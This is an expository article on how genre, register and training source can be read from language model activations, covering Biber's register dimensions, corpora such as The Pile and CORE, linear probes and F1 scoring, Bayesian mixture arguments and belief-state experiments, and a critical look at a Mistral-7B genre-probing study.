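# Genre, Register and Source Type in Language Model Activations

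## Genre, register and source, and how they are read from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers train these models on many kinds of writing, including computer code, court opinions, forum posts, novels and scientific papers, usually without labeling each text by kind. As a model processes a text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers can often use these to identify what kind of text it is. This research draws on corpus linguistics, in which researchers have measured the differences between kinds of writing since the 1980s, and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

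Water boils at about 88 °C in La Paz, Bolivia, which is about 3,600 metres above sea level. An encyclopedia entry might read "The boiling point of water in La Paz, Bolivia, is approximately 88 °C." A forum reply might give the same fact as "yeah I think it's the altitude, my pasta took forever in La Paz because water boils at like 88 there". A short story might include it in a passage such as "She had put the beans on at noon and at six they were still hard. Water boiled at eighty-eight degrees in La Paz, her grandmother said, and no one hurried it."

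The topic, what a text is about, is much the same in all of these, but the genre differs. A genre is a conventional kind of document, such as an encyclopedia entry, a forum reply or a short story. Register is the style of language that goes with a situation of use. Someone typing quickly to a stranger with a cooking problem writes *I think* and *it's* and skips the capital letter, but would write differently in a lab report. Format is the visible layout, such as the entry's bold headword and numbered references or the thread's usernames and indented quotations. The quotations above leave out the format, but their sentences still sound different from one another. Training source is the collection or website a training document came from, and it matches genre only roughly. GitHub, the code-hosting site, supplies programs, but also plain-English installation instructions and the text of software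 licences.

### Register as linguists measure it

Linguists separate genre from register more sharply than most computer scientists do. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad treat them as two perspectives on the same texts. Register features are words and structures that could turn up in any text but are especially common throughout one variety because they suit its purpose. Conversation, for example, has a higher proportion of questions and first- and second-person pronouns than news reports do, because two people are talking to each other. Genre features are conventions for building a complete text, such as the greeting of a letter, and may occur only once, often at the beginning or end. As Argamon pointed out in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019), much computational work uses "genre", "register" and "text type" interchangeably and takes whatever categories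 a corpus supplies.

The linguist Douglas Biber measured register with a method he called multidimensional analysis. For his 1988 study he used software to count 67 linguistic features, among them past-tense verbs, contractions and passives, in each text of a broad collection of spoken and written British English. He converted the counts to rates per 1,000 words, so that each text became a row of 67 numbers. Then he applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of variables that rise and fall together. It produced seven groups, called factors, in which every feature has a weight between −1 and 1. He decided what each factor was about only after seeing which features had large weights. The case study *Conversation and speech in American English*, a worked exercise in the method, lists the features behind each factor, and a selection follows.

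| Factor | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational production | verbs of thought (*think*, *feel*), contractions, present tense, *I* and *you* | nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns |
| 2. Narrative concerns | past tense, perfect aspect, *she* and *they*, verbs of speech (*say*, *reply*) | none |
| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with *who* or *which*, nouns in *-tion* or *-ness* | adverbs of time and place |
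| 4. Overt persuasion | infinitives, *will* and *should*, *if*, verbs such as *urge* | none |
| 5. Abstract information | *therefore*, *however*, passives | none |
| 6. Informational elaboration in real time | *that*-clauses after verbs, *this* and *those* before nouns | none |
| 7. Academic hedging | *seem*, *appear* | none |

The forum reply about La Paz has five markers of factor 1 in one line: a verb of thought, a dropped *that* after it, a contraction, first-person pronouns and *because*. The story has the past tense, the perfect *had put*, the pronoun *she* and the verb *said*, which are all markers of factor 2. The encyclopedia sentence is mostly nouns and prepositions, which lower its factor 1 score.

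To score a new text on a factor, analysts measure how many standard deviations each feature's rate is above or below the corpus average. They then add these values for features with positive weights and subtract them for features with negative weights. Factor 1 has 23 features to add and 5 to subtract.

The number of dimensions depends on the texts and features analysed. Biber's seventh factor rests on a single feature, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which applies his analysis to English, uses six dimensions. For Czech it uses a model with eight dimensions drawn from 137 features. Argamon reports that studies of other corpora have mostly recovered the same main factors, though a study of Twitter found one dimension that chiefly reflected tweet length. The Twitter result is a caution for everything that follows, because a statistical method will detect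 whatever varies in the data, whether or not the researcher meant to study it.

### Two sets of labels

Work on activations usually starts from ready-made labels, and two label sets matter most here. *The Pile* (2021) describes an English training corpus of 825.18 GiB of text from 22 sources, released by the research group EleutherAI. The largest source, Pile-CC, is text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It takes up 227.12 GiB, or 27.5% of the files on disk. A full training pass repeats some of the other sources, which brings the total to 1,254.20 GiB and lowers Pile-CC's share to 18.11%. Every document comes with its source, so researchers don't have to label the documents themselves. Some source labels are much more specific than others. "GitHub" narrows down the kind of text considerably, while "Pile-CC" covers nearly anything found on a web page.

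The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) contains 48,452 documents labelled by human readers. Its compilers sampled the documents from the results of Google searches for common three-word English sequences, run in late 2012. Four crowd workers labelled each document, using a decision tree that began with the situation of the text and led to one of eight main registers and, where possible, one of 47 narrower ones. A label was kept if at least two of the four chose it. When the votes split two and two, such as between narrative and opinion, the document kept both labels because the compilers thought it was probably a mixture. *Neurobiber* (2025), a fast tagger for Biber-style features, plots CORE's registers along principal components, which are statistically similar to Biber's factors, so the corpus can be used for both human-labelled registers and Biber-style analysis.

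Users of CORE often merge its categories. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) merged them into eight classes, the largest containing 6,992 news reports and the smallest 214 instructional texts. They call their subject genre, though most of the classes are closer to registers as defined above. The boundary between news reports and sports reports probably depends more on topic than on genre or register.

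### Inside the model

Software splits a text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in all but small models, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each token's vector separately. Each part takes the token's running vector as input and adds its result to it. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

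By the later layers, the vector at a token can hold much more than the token's identity, since each layer can add information from the preceding text. The word *water* can therefore have quite different vectors in the forum reply and in the short story. In a model that predicts the next token, information travels only forward, so the vector at the first word of a document cannot reflect anything that comes after it.

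A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP that produces one number per token. A model could in principle track legal prose with one neuron that is active on legal text and quiet elsewhere. It could also spread the property over many entries of the activation vector, in which case researchers look for a direction, which is a fixed vector *d* in the same space. The dot product *h* · *d*, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, measures how far an activation *h* extends along *d*. There are several ways to find such directions, including sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of them without labels. When labels are available, the usual tool is the linear probe.

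### The linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. For a yes-or-no label, such as "legal prose", it computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the activation vector from one layer of the model, *w* is a vector of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is the bias, a single number that shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so *p* can serve as the estimated probability that the label applies. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the legal passages and low for the others, while the language model stays frozen. For example, with three entries instead of thousands, let *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and *b* = −0.5. The dot product is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, adding *b* gives 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62. Since *w* is the same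 for every passage, training a probe amounts to finding a direction in activation space. With more than two classes, each class gets its own *w* and *b*, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score.

The model produces one vector per token, but the probe takes one per passage. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues cut texts into chunks, mostly paragraphs, ran each chunk through Mistral-7B (an open model with seven billion parameters) and averaged the activations across its tokens at each layer. They rescaled the data to zero mean and unit variance and trained several standard shallow classifiers.

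For a linear probe, averaging has a simple consequence. If a passage has T tokens with vectors h₁ to h_T and the average is h̄, then

w · h̄ + b = (1/T) Σ (w · hₜ + b)

so the score of the average is the average of the tokens' scores. A trait that runs through the whole passage counts in full. A greeting that takes up five tokens out of 200 contributes a fortieth of the total, unless attention carries its effect forward into the vectors of later tokens. On the face of it, then, averaging favours register, in Biber and Conrad's sense, over the one-off conventions that mark a genre.

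Biber's factor scores have the same algebraic form as a probe's score, in that both are weighted sums of standardized averages over a text. Biber's averages are rates per 1,000 words. He chose his 67 features by hand and grouped them without labels, whereas a probe takes thousands of numbers that nobody designed and learns its weights from labelled examples, so it is much clearer what a Biber score measures.

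### Scoring a probe

Researchers test a probe on passages kept out of its training; Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues held back 20% of theirs. Accuracy, the share of passages the probe labels correctly, is misleading when one class dominates, as Argamon notes. If a test set has 90 news reports and 10 how-to texts, a probe that labels every passage "news" is 90% accurate, even though it can't distinguish the two genres.

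Macro F1 can be low when a probe does badly on a rare class, even if its accuracy is high. For each class, precision is the share of passages given the label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of passages in the class that get the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. On a set of 90 news reports and 10 how-to texts, a probe that always answers "news" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 on news, so its F1 there is 0.95. Its F1 on how-to texts is 0, which gives a macro F1 of 0.47. A probe that finds six of the ten how-to texts and wrongly labels four news reports as how-to has an F1 of 0.60 on how-to texts and 0.96 on news. Its macro F1 is 0.78, while its accuracy is 92%, only two points higher than the first probe's.

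Some published results on CORE use micro-averaged F1 instead of macro F1. Micro F1 pools all decisions before computing the score, which gives common registers more weight. Two F1 figures for the same corpus may therefore not be comparable. Macro F1 is noisy when some classes are small. In the eight-class version of CORE, instructional texts account for an eighth of the macro F1 score, but there are only 214 of them, and a random 20% is about 43.

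### Reading a label and using it

A high macro F1 shows that a classifier can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. Some of the information comes directly from the words in the text, since contractions and pronouns reveal register and even an untrained network passes on traces of its input. To control for this, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same classifiers on a copy of Mistral-7B with random parameters. They take a better score on the real model as evidence of true representations rather than spurious correlation. The control does show that training added information a probe can exploit. But that information may not be genre, since a trained model also represents topic and layout better than a random one does, and the control doesn't test whether the model uses it.

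Researchers test whether a model uses information about genre, register or source by changing its activations. In an ablation, they remove part of the activation, for instance the component along a unit vector *d*, by replacing *h* with h − (h · d)d. They then measure how well the model predicts the next token. If its predictions get worse on legal text and stay the same elsewhere, the model was relying on that direction for legal text. In steering, they add a multiple of *d* to the activation while the model generates text and check whether the output reads more like legal writing.

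A probe can score almost perfectly using a direction *w* that fails both tests, because training chooses *w* only for how well it separates the labels. For example, published fiction uses curly quotation marks far more often than forum posts do. A probe could separate the two using the trace those marks leave in the activations, and removing that trace might impair little besides the model's ability to choose the right closing quotation mark.

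## Why predicting text rewards identifying the kind of document

A model that uses information about the kind of document it is reading predicts the next word better, and training rewards better predictions.

### The mixture formula

Suppose that every training document comes from one source, such as a forum or an encyclopedia, and that the sources differ in how they continue a text. Write *x* for the text so far, *w* for a possible next word and *f* for a source. The probability of *w* is then a sum over the sources:

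p(w | x) = Σ_f p(w | x, f) × p(f | x)

The term p(w | x, f) is the probability of the word in a document from source *f*. The term p(f | x) is the belief over sources, meaning the probabilities that the text so far gives to each kind of document it might belong to. Bayes' rule gives this belief as

p(f | x) = p(x | f) × p(f) / Σ_g p(x | g) × p(g)

where p(f), the prior, is the share of documents that come from *f*, and *g* runs over all the sources.

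Suppose a corpus consists of 90% forum posts and 10% encyclopedia entries. A model reads a text in which each sentence, given the sentences before it, is four times as likely in an encyclopedia entry as in a forum post. The odds that the text is an encyclopedia entry start at 1 to 9 and quadruple with each sentence. Suppose also that the word *approximately* has a probability of 0.2 at the next position in an encyclopedia entry and 0.02 in a forum post.

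| Sentences read | Odds, encyclopedia to forum | Belief in the encyclopedia | Probability of *approximately* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.178 |

Training penalizes a model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose the text is an encyclopedia entry, and consider only whether the next word is *approximately*. A predictor that keeps its prior gives the word 0.038, and its expected loss is 0.27 bits higher than that of a predictor with access to the source label. A predictor that has updated on three sentences gives the word 0.178, and its expected loss is only 0.002 bits higher. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) generalize this comparison in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, where they equate the avoidable part of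 a learner's expected log loss with the expected KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the fully informed predictor and the learner.

A predictor that follows the mixture formula also has only a limited extra loss from starting without the label. It gives a whole document *x* the probability Σ_g p(g) × p(x | g), which is at least p(f) × p(x | f) because no term in the sum is negative. Its total loss on a document from *f* therefore exceeds the informed predictor's loss by at most log(1/p(f)). For the encyclopedia entry, that limit is 3.3 bits, however long the document is. The predictor that never updates loses 0.27 bits at every position like the one above, so it passes 3.3 bits after 13 such positions. With N equally common sources, the limit is log N, or log(N)/τ per word over a text of τ words. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023),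 a survey, reports an upper bound of the same form for data from a mixture of N transformers.

### Evidence adds up in log-odds

The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With *E* for the encyclopedia and *F* for the forum,

log [p(E | x) / p(F | x)] = log [p(E) / p(F)] + Σ_t log [p(x_t | earlier text, E) / p(x_t | earlier text, F)]

where x_t is the token at position *t*. In the example the log-odds start at −2.20, each sentence adds log 4, or 1.39, and after three sentences they reach 1.96. A sentence four times likelier in a forum would subtract 1.39 again.

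A model could store this quantity along a single direction, since the residual stream is itself a running sum. A linear probe aligned with that direction would output p(E | x), because the sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability. But the formula specifies only what a good predictor outputs, so the network need not compute it this way.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can at least accumulate evidence in this way. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied sequences in which hidden weights, different for each sequence, determine how strongly each of the last few tokens influences the next one. They built a simplified three-layer transformer by hand. The first layer estimates, for every token, how likely each earlier position was to have produced it. The second sums these estimates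 along the sequence, and the third converts the sums into weights with a softmax, which extends the sigmoid to more than two options. Transformers trained from scratch closely matched this construction in their predictions and attention patterns. The task resembles identifying the kind of document because the network collects evidence token by token about something fixed for the whole sequence. However, the hidden weights concern positions within a sequence, not kinds of document, and the network sums probabilities instead of log ratios.

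### Belief states in small transformers

Nobody can write down the ideal belief over sources for real text, because p(x | f) is unknown for a source such as forum posts. Researchers have therefore used artificial data, where they know the process that generated each sequence.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated their data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, but one who knows all the probabilities can assign a probability to each state and update the list after every token. This list is the belief state. If η is the belief written as a row of numbers, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of moving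 from each state to each other state while emitting token *x*, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new entries sum to 1.

Their main process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state emits one particular letter 77% of the time. With the published tables, an observer who starts by giving each state a probability of one third updates to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after an A. If a B follows, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

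Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, a 64-entry residual stream and a context of ten tokens to predict the next letter, without showing it the states or the tables. For every possible input, they computed the ideal belief *b* and fitted a linear regression, b ≈ Wa + c, to predict it from the activation *a*. This is like a linear probe, except that the target is a list of probabilities instead of a label. In the final layer, they found a two-dimensional plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal.

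A regression from 64 dimensions to three may find a pattern by chance, so they ran several controls. When they fitted it on 20% of the model's inputs, the error on the other 80% was about as low as before. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal was indistinct at early training checkpoints and sharpened as the model's log loss fell.

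In Mess3, each belief corresponds to exactly one set of next-letter probabilities, so the plane might represent only the model's output. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. This process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The regression failed on each layer's activations separately but succeeded on the activations of all layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

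The result matters for genre because two kinds of document can have the same next-word probabilities and still differ ten words later. A network that kept only those probabilities would lose the difference. The network in this experiment retained it, although it was trained only to predict the next token at each position.

Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs are present in the network but did not test whether it computes them by Bayesian updating. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. The linear storage seen in trained networks is therefore an empirical fact about training, and could fail to appear elsewhere.

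### Data from several sources

The hidden state in Mess3 changes as the sequence goes on, but a document stays a patent or a short story from beginning to end. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a hidden variable that stays fixed in this way. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training. Xie and colleagues proposed that it arises because training documents are coherent over long stretches, so predicting the later parts requires inferring a shared latent concept from the earlier ones. In their account, the model at test time infers the concept that the prompt's examples share. Both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) learned in context on the paper's synthetic data set. If Xie and colleagues are right, recognizing a genre from its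 opening and recognizing a task from its examples are the same kind of inference.

Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) provide the closest experimental model of identifying a source in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*. They trained a transformer on sequences from two versions of Mess3 with different probabilities. Each 127-letter sequence came entirely from one version, picked with equal chance. Both versions use the same three letters, so no single letter reveals the source.

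The ideal belief here has six entries, three states for each source. Ray and colleagues show that it always splits into parts of the form

(p(f₁ | x) × η₁, p(f₂ | x) × η₂)

where η₁ is the belief over the states of the first source, worked out as if no other source existed, and η₂ is the same for the second. Each source's triangle grows as evidence for that source accumulates and shrinks towards zero as the evidence turns against it. From the residual stream after the third of the model's four layers, a linear map recovered the six numbers on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985. On an untrained network, the control that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also used, the figure was about 0.45.

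The three entries for one source sum to p(f | x), so a linear readout of all six numbers also contains a linear readout of the belief over sources. This readout gives the probability rather than the log-odds, but the difference doesn't matter for a probe that only chooses between two sources, because the probability crosses 0.5 exactly where the log-odds cross zero.

Ray and colleagues caution that some long sequences remain about equally likely under both versions, or are more likely under the wrong one. They also note that the geometry was clearest when the network's initial weights were small, and that the same information could be arranged differently in the same number of dimensions, with the belief over sources stored separately from the beliefs over states.

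Documents differ in both topic and source, and a model might represent the two separately or together. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on five parallel processes, with each combination of outputs merged into one token. Representing every joint combination would take 242 dimensions, while representing the processes separately would take ten. The activations settled at about ten, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others. When the processes depended on each other, the networks still tended to separate them early in training, even though this made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions later. This makes a distinct direction for genre plausible, though genre and topic are strongly linked in real corpora.

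Large models trained on ordinary text show something similar when the prompt supplies an artificial process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models of up to nine billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then leveled off. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear regression recovered the belief over hidden states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also overwrote the belief at the last ten positions. In the later layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those the inserted belief implies, whereas a random belief had no such effect.

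Balcells and colleagues describe two inferences, one about which process is generating the sequence and one about that process's current state. They probed for the belief about the state after the predictions had leveled off, so the experiment gives little evidence about how these models store a belief over processes, which is the counterpart of genre. They also can't rule out that the overwriting worked only through the part of the belief that determines the next letter.

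### What carries over to real corpora

The mixture formula holds for any way of dividing up the documents, so *f* could be the genre, the website, the author, the topic or the presence of numbered headings. The theory therefore predicts that a good model will track whichever distinctions change what comes next, whether or not linguists or corpus compilers have named them. A probe trained on genre labels may find a direction that tracks a finer or coarser distinction than genre.

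The toy sources are also much simpler than real ones. The two versions of Mess3 are exactly defined and separate, and each sequence comes from only one. Real genres shade into each other, and some documents mix them, as the split votes in CORE suggest. The 2024 experiments used three to five states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that the full set of beliefs for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold only a compressed version. Nobody knows what that compression would keep. Large models also don't predict text optimally, so the argument from optimal prediction applies to them only approximately.

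Even so, experiments on real text can test some of the theory's predictions. One is that a probe should identify the genre more accurately in longer passages, because the model has seen more evidence. At the start of a document, the model has little more than the prior, unless the developer has supplied the source as an input. The opening should provide much of the evidence about genre, which is also why the first lines of a prompt can change what a model writes next.

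The theory also predicts that easily confused genres take longer to separate. In the invented example, the belief in the encyclopedia passes 95% after four sentences. If each sentence were only 1.2 times likelier in an encyclopedia, it would take 29. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, describe a hierarchy in which a reader of text settles "language, genre, author, and attitude" in turn. In one of their toy data sets, some sequences mention a Mr. Wonka and the others a Mr. Dursley, so the first mention of either name identifies the kind of sequence. Sources that use the same tokens in different proportions, like two biased coins, separate only gradually. A legal contract and a Python script should be closer to the Wonka and Dursley case, while a news report and an opinion column, which share most of their vocabulary, should be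 closer to the biased coins.

Riechers and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences from many coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. When they tested such a model on a fair coin, its loss rose at first, because the first few flips nearly always look as if they came from a biased coin. With a large number of coins, the remaining excess uncertainty fell in inverse proportion to the length of the sequence, so halving it took twice as many flips. Registers that differ by degree, such as more and less formal news writing, may behave more like the many coins than like a choice between two sources.

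Better accuracy on longer passages would be weak support for the theory, since a simple word-counting classifier also improves with more words. Stronger evidence would be that the model's internal estimate of the document type builds up from token to token, and that the model's predictions get worse when researchers remove that estimate.

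## Probes that classify genre and register

### Clusters without labels

Sentences from different collections form separate clusters in a language model's activations, and these clusters can be found without labels. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 English sentences from each of five collections: European Union legislation, European Medicines Agency documents, software manuals and interface text, translations of the Koran, and film and television subtitles. They ran each sentence through a pretrained model and averaged the last layer's activations over its tokens. Then they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which models the points as overlapping clouds and assigns each point to its most likely cloud. The number of clouds must be chosen in advance, and they tried 5, 10 and 15.

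They scored the clustering by purity. Each cluster is named after the collection that supplied most of its sentences, and purity is the share of all sentences that come from the collection their cluster is named after. Several clusters may share a name, so purity tends to rise with the number of clusters. The figures below, apart from LDA's, are for vectors reduced by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most.

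| Representation | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.66% | 88.02% | 88.37% |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.61% | 89.04% | 89.94% |
| GPT-2 | 70.30% | 84.76% | 82.56% |
| word2vec (one fixed vector per word) | 53.65% | 68.14% | 73.44% |
| LDA (a topic model fitted to these sentences alone) | 24.31% | 26.73% | 30.79% |

BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words and read a sentence from both sides, while GPT-2, like current chat models, learned to predict the next word and reads only from left to right. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that GPT-2 clustered less well because a vector early in a sentence reflects only the words before it. Without PCA, GPT-2's purity fell to 37.82% at five clusters, while BERT-base stayed at 85.74%. With five collections of equal size, purity can't go below 20%, because the largest group in a cluster always makes up at least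 a fifth of it. The paper's figure of 15.08% for random assignment must therefore come from a different calculation.

The misplaced sentences averaged 11.62 tokens, against 20.5 for the whole set, which fits the idea that a model needs text to accumulate evidence. Many were in a cluster that suited their topic. For example, the subtitle "Oxygen supply at 50%" and a heading about viruses from a legal text were both grouped with the medical documents. Others matched their cluster in style. Of the 372 sentences from other collections in the subtitles cluster, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of the whole set. Pronouns and questions are marks of conversation in Biber and Conrad's account of register, so the clusters reflect register as well as topic. But the five collections differ in topic, register and genre together, so cluster purity can't separate the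 effects of the three.

### Labelled paragraphs from Mistral-7B

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues produced most of their own labels. They wrote 68 prompts by hand, such as a request for a tale about a machine that predicts the future, and asked the assistant version of Mistral-7B for similar ones. They removed gibberish and off-topic prompts, which left 669. The same model answered each prompt in at most 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo Preview then cut the answers into sections and labelled each section as instructional, explanatory, narrative, speech, code or "other". People reviewed the labels and removed sections they judged mislabelled.

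The five named classes contain 1,159 instructional chunks, 699 explanatory, 548 speech, 542 narrative and 290 code. For comparison, the team also used its eight merged CORE classes: news report, informational, opinion, sports report, personal blog, persuasion, discussion and instructional. These eight classes contain 23,323 texts, a little under half of CORE.

The team trained shallow classifiers with default settings on activations averaged over each chunk, taken from the residual stream and the output of every attention and MLP component. On the held-out 20%, the best macro F1 was 0.98 for the generated text and 0.71 for CORE, while a classifier that always predicted the largest class would score about 0.11 and 0.06. Scores were higher in later layers.

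The two main scores are the best among many combinations of classifier and layer. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they probably used the test set both to choose the best combination and to score it, which would inflate the scores slightly. Their conclusion refers to "linear probe models", but their methods section describes a mixture of shallow classifiers, so the 0.98 score alone doesn't show that one direction per class is enough.

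### What random weights control for

Averaged activations give a probe a good deal of usable information even in the control network, the copy of Mistral-7B with random parameters.

Before the first layer, the vector at a token depends only on which token it is. Write e(v) for the vector of vocabulary entry *v*, and f_v for the share of the passage's tokens that are *v*. The average vector is then Σ_v f_v e(v), and a linear probe computes

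w · h̄ + b = Σ_v f_v (w · e(v)) + b

A linear probe on the average of a text's token embeddings computes a weighted sum of token frequencies, where the weight of token v is the dot product of the probe's vector *w* and the embedding e(v). Even if the embeddings are random, different tokens have different vectors, so training can find a *w* that gives useful weights to braces, semicolons or *she said*. Mistral-7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 4,096 entries per vector, so the probe can't set every weight freely, but it can come close to a word-count classifier. The residual stream carries these token vectors into the later layers.

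The random-network control tests whether a trained network offers more than a rough word count. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report that the trained model consistently scores higher than the control, which they take as evidence of real representations. A LessWrong forum post by the same project, *modelling trajectories interim results*, is much less confident. In it, the team describes a "surprisingly small gap" between the trained and random networks and concludes that the probes seem to rely more on spurious correlations than on meaningful features. The post also gives 98% for CORE and 71% for the generated text, while the paper has these figures the other way round. The paper's order is almost certainly right, since the paper explains at length why CORE is harder.

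The trained network did better on both readings, but they differ over how much that matters. A small gap can be important near the top of the scale, where a rise from 0.95 to 0.98 would remove more than half of the remaining shortfall. Still, the post's caution seems more appropriate for the generated text. Word counts alone should mostly be enough to separate C++ from a fable, and the trained network has little room to improve on a control that already scores well.

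Researchers can check whether information is leaking from the training set to the test set by shuffling the labels and retraining the probe. Without leakage, its score on new passages should drop to chance. This team did not report such a test, although the way they built their data gives a reason to run one.

### Chunks from the same text

An answer to one prompt usually yielded several chunks, about six on average if each prompt produced one text (3,914 chunks from 669 prompts). Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues don't mention keeping the chunks of a text together in the 80/20 split, so chunks from the same text probably ended up in both the training and test sets. If chunks were assigned individually at random, a test chunk from a six-chunk text would have a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of sharing its text with at least one training chunk.

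The paper's sample includes a story about an inventor called Archimedes in the city of Zephyra, in which GPT-4 labelled four paragraphs as narrative. A probe trained on three of them could recognise the fourth by its names and subject, without learning any general feature of narrative. Holding out whole texts from training avoids this problem.

In the same sample, GPT-4 labelled one paragraph of the story explanatory because it describes the inventor's machine, with its gears and pendulums. The whole document is a short story, so the labels track what a paragraph does, which is closer to register than to genre.

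The sample may also explain a discrepancy in the chunk counts. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues give 3,914 chunks in their text, but the classes in their table add up to 3,238, and they don't explain the difference. GPT-4 had marked the story's title and its unfinished final line as "other", a label missing from the table. If the missing 676 chunks are the "other" ones, the probes never had to classify headings, fragments or lead-in lines, and the task was easier than sorting everything a model writes.

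Two further choices probably improved the probes' results. The team generated all the passages with a single model, either the one they probed or a close relative, so the passages vary less than human writing would. They also discarded chunks with wrong labels, which may have removed many of the borderline ones, where a machine and a human reader disagreed.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also plotted the generated chunks and the CORE texts using a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns each text into a single vector. They used PHATE to reduce the vectors to two dimensions, with 200 random samples per class. The generated chunks form fairly distinct clusters, while the CORE texts overlap heavily. The overlap suggests that CORE's classes are hard for models in general to separate, but it is not evidence about Mistral-7B's activations, and classes that overlap in two dimensions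 may still be separable in the full space.

### Why web registers score lower

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the lower CORE score to the larger number of classes and their similarity. Similarity probably matters more. Code has indentation, brackets and keywords that rarely occur in a fable, while an opinion piece and a news report can share a topic, vocabulary, layout and even a website. A personal blog post may offer opinions, report events and give instructions on a single page.

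Human readers also disagree about web registers. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) introduces French and Swedish counterparts of CORE. Agreement between annotators, measured before they discussed difficult cases, was 78% F1 for French and 84% for Swedish. A document could carry several labels, and texts whose register the annotators could not settle went into a separate class. CORE's crowd workers sometimes disagreed too. A probe that has to name one class per text is scored against fairly noisy labels, so no probe could score close to 1.

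A purpose-built classifier performs similarly on the same corpus. In *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web*, Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2022) reached an F1 of 68% with their best system, which used BERT. Their label set differs from the eight merged classes, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.71, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the texts and their labels. They note that most earlier studies used preselected classes with well-defined characteristics. The generated data set also has classes of this kind, including narrative, code and instructions.

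The small classes probably also lower the macro F1. The training set had only about 171 instructional texts, compared with about 5,600 news reports.

In Mistral-7B, probes on averaged activations almost perfectly distinguish kinds of text that differ in nearly every respect, and they distinguish kinds that overlap about as well as a dedicated classifier does. It is not settled how much the trained network adds to either score beyond what word counts alone would give.

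### Excerpt length and depth

A probe that reads only the last token of a passage avoids the word-count problem. That token's vector initially represents only the token itself, so any information it later carries about the rest of the passage must have come through attention. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) used this method on novels. They cut each book into pieces of 8 to 128 tokens, ignoring sentence boundaries, and recorded the last token's vector after each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model from Meta.

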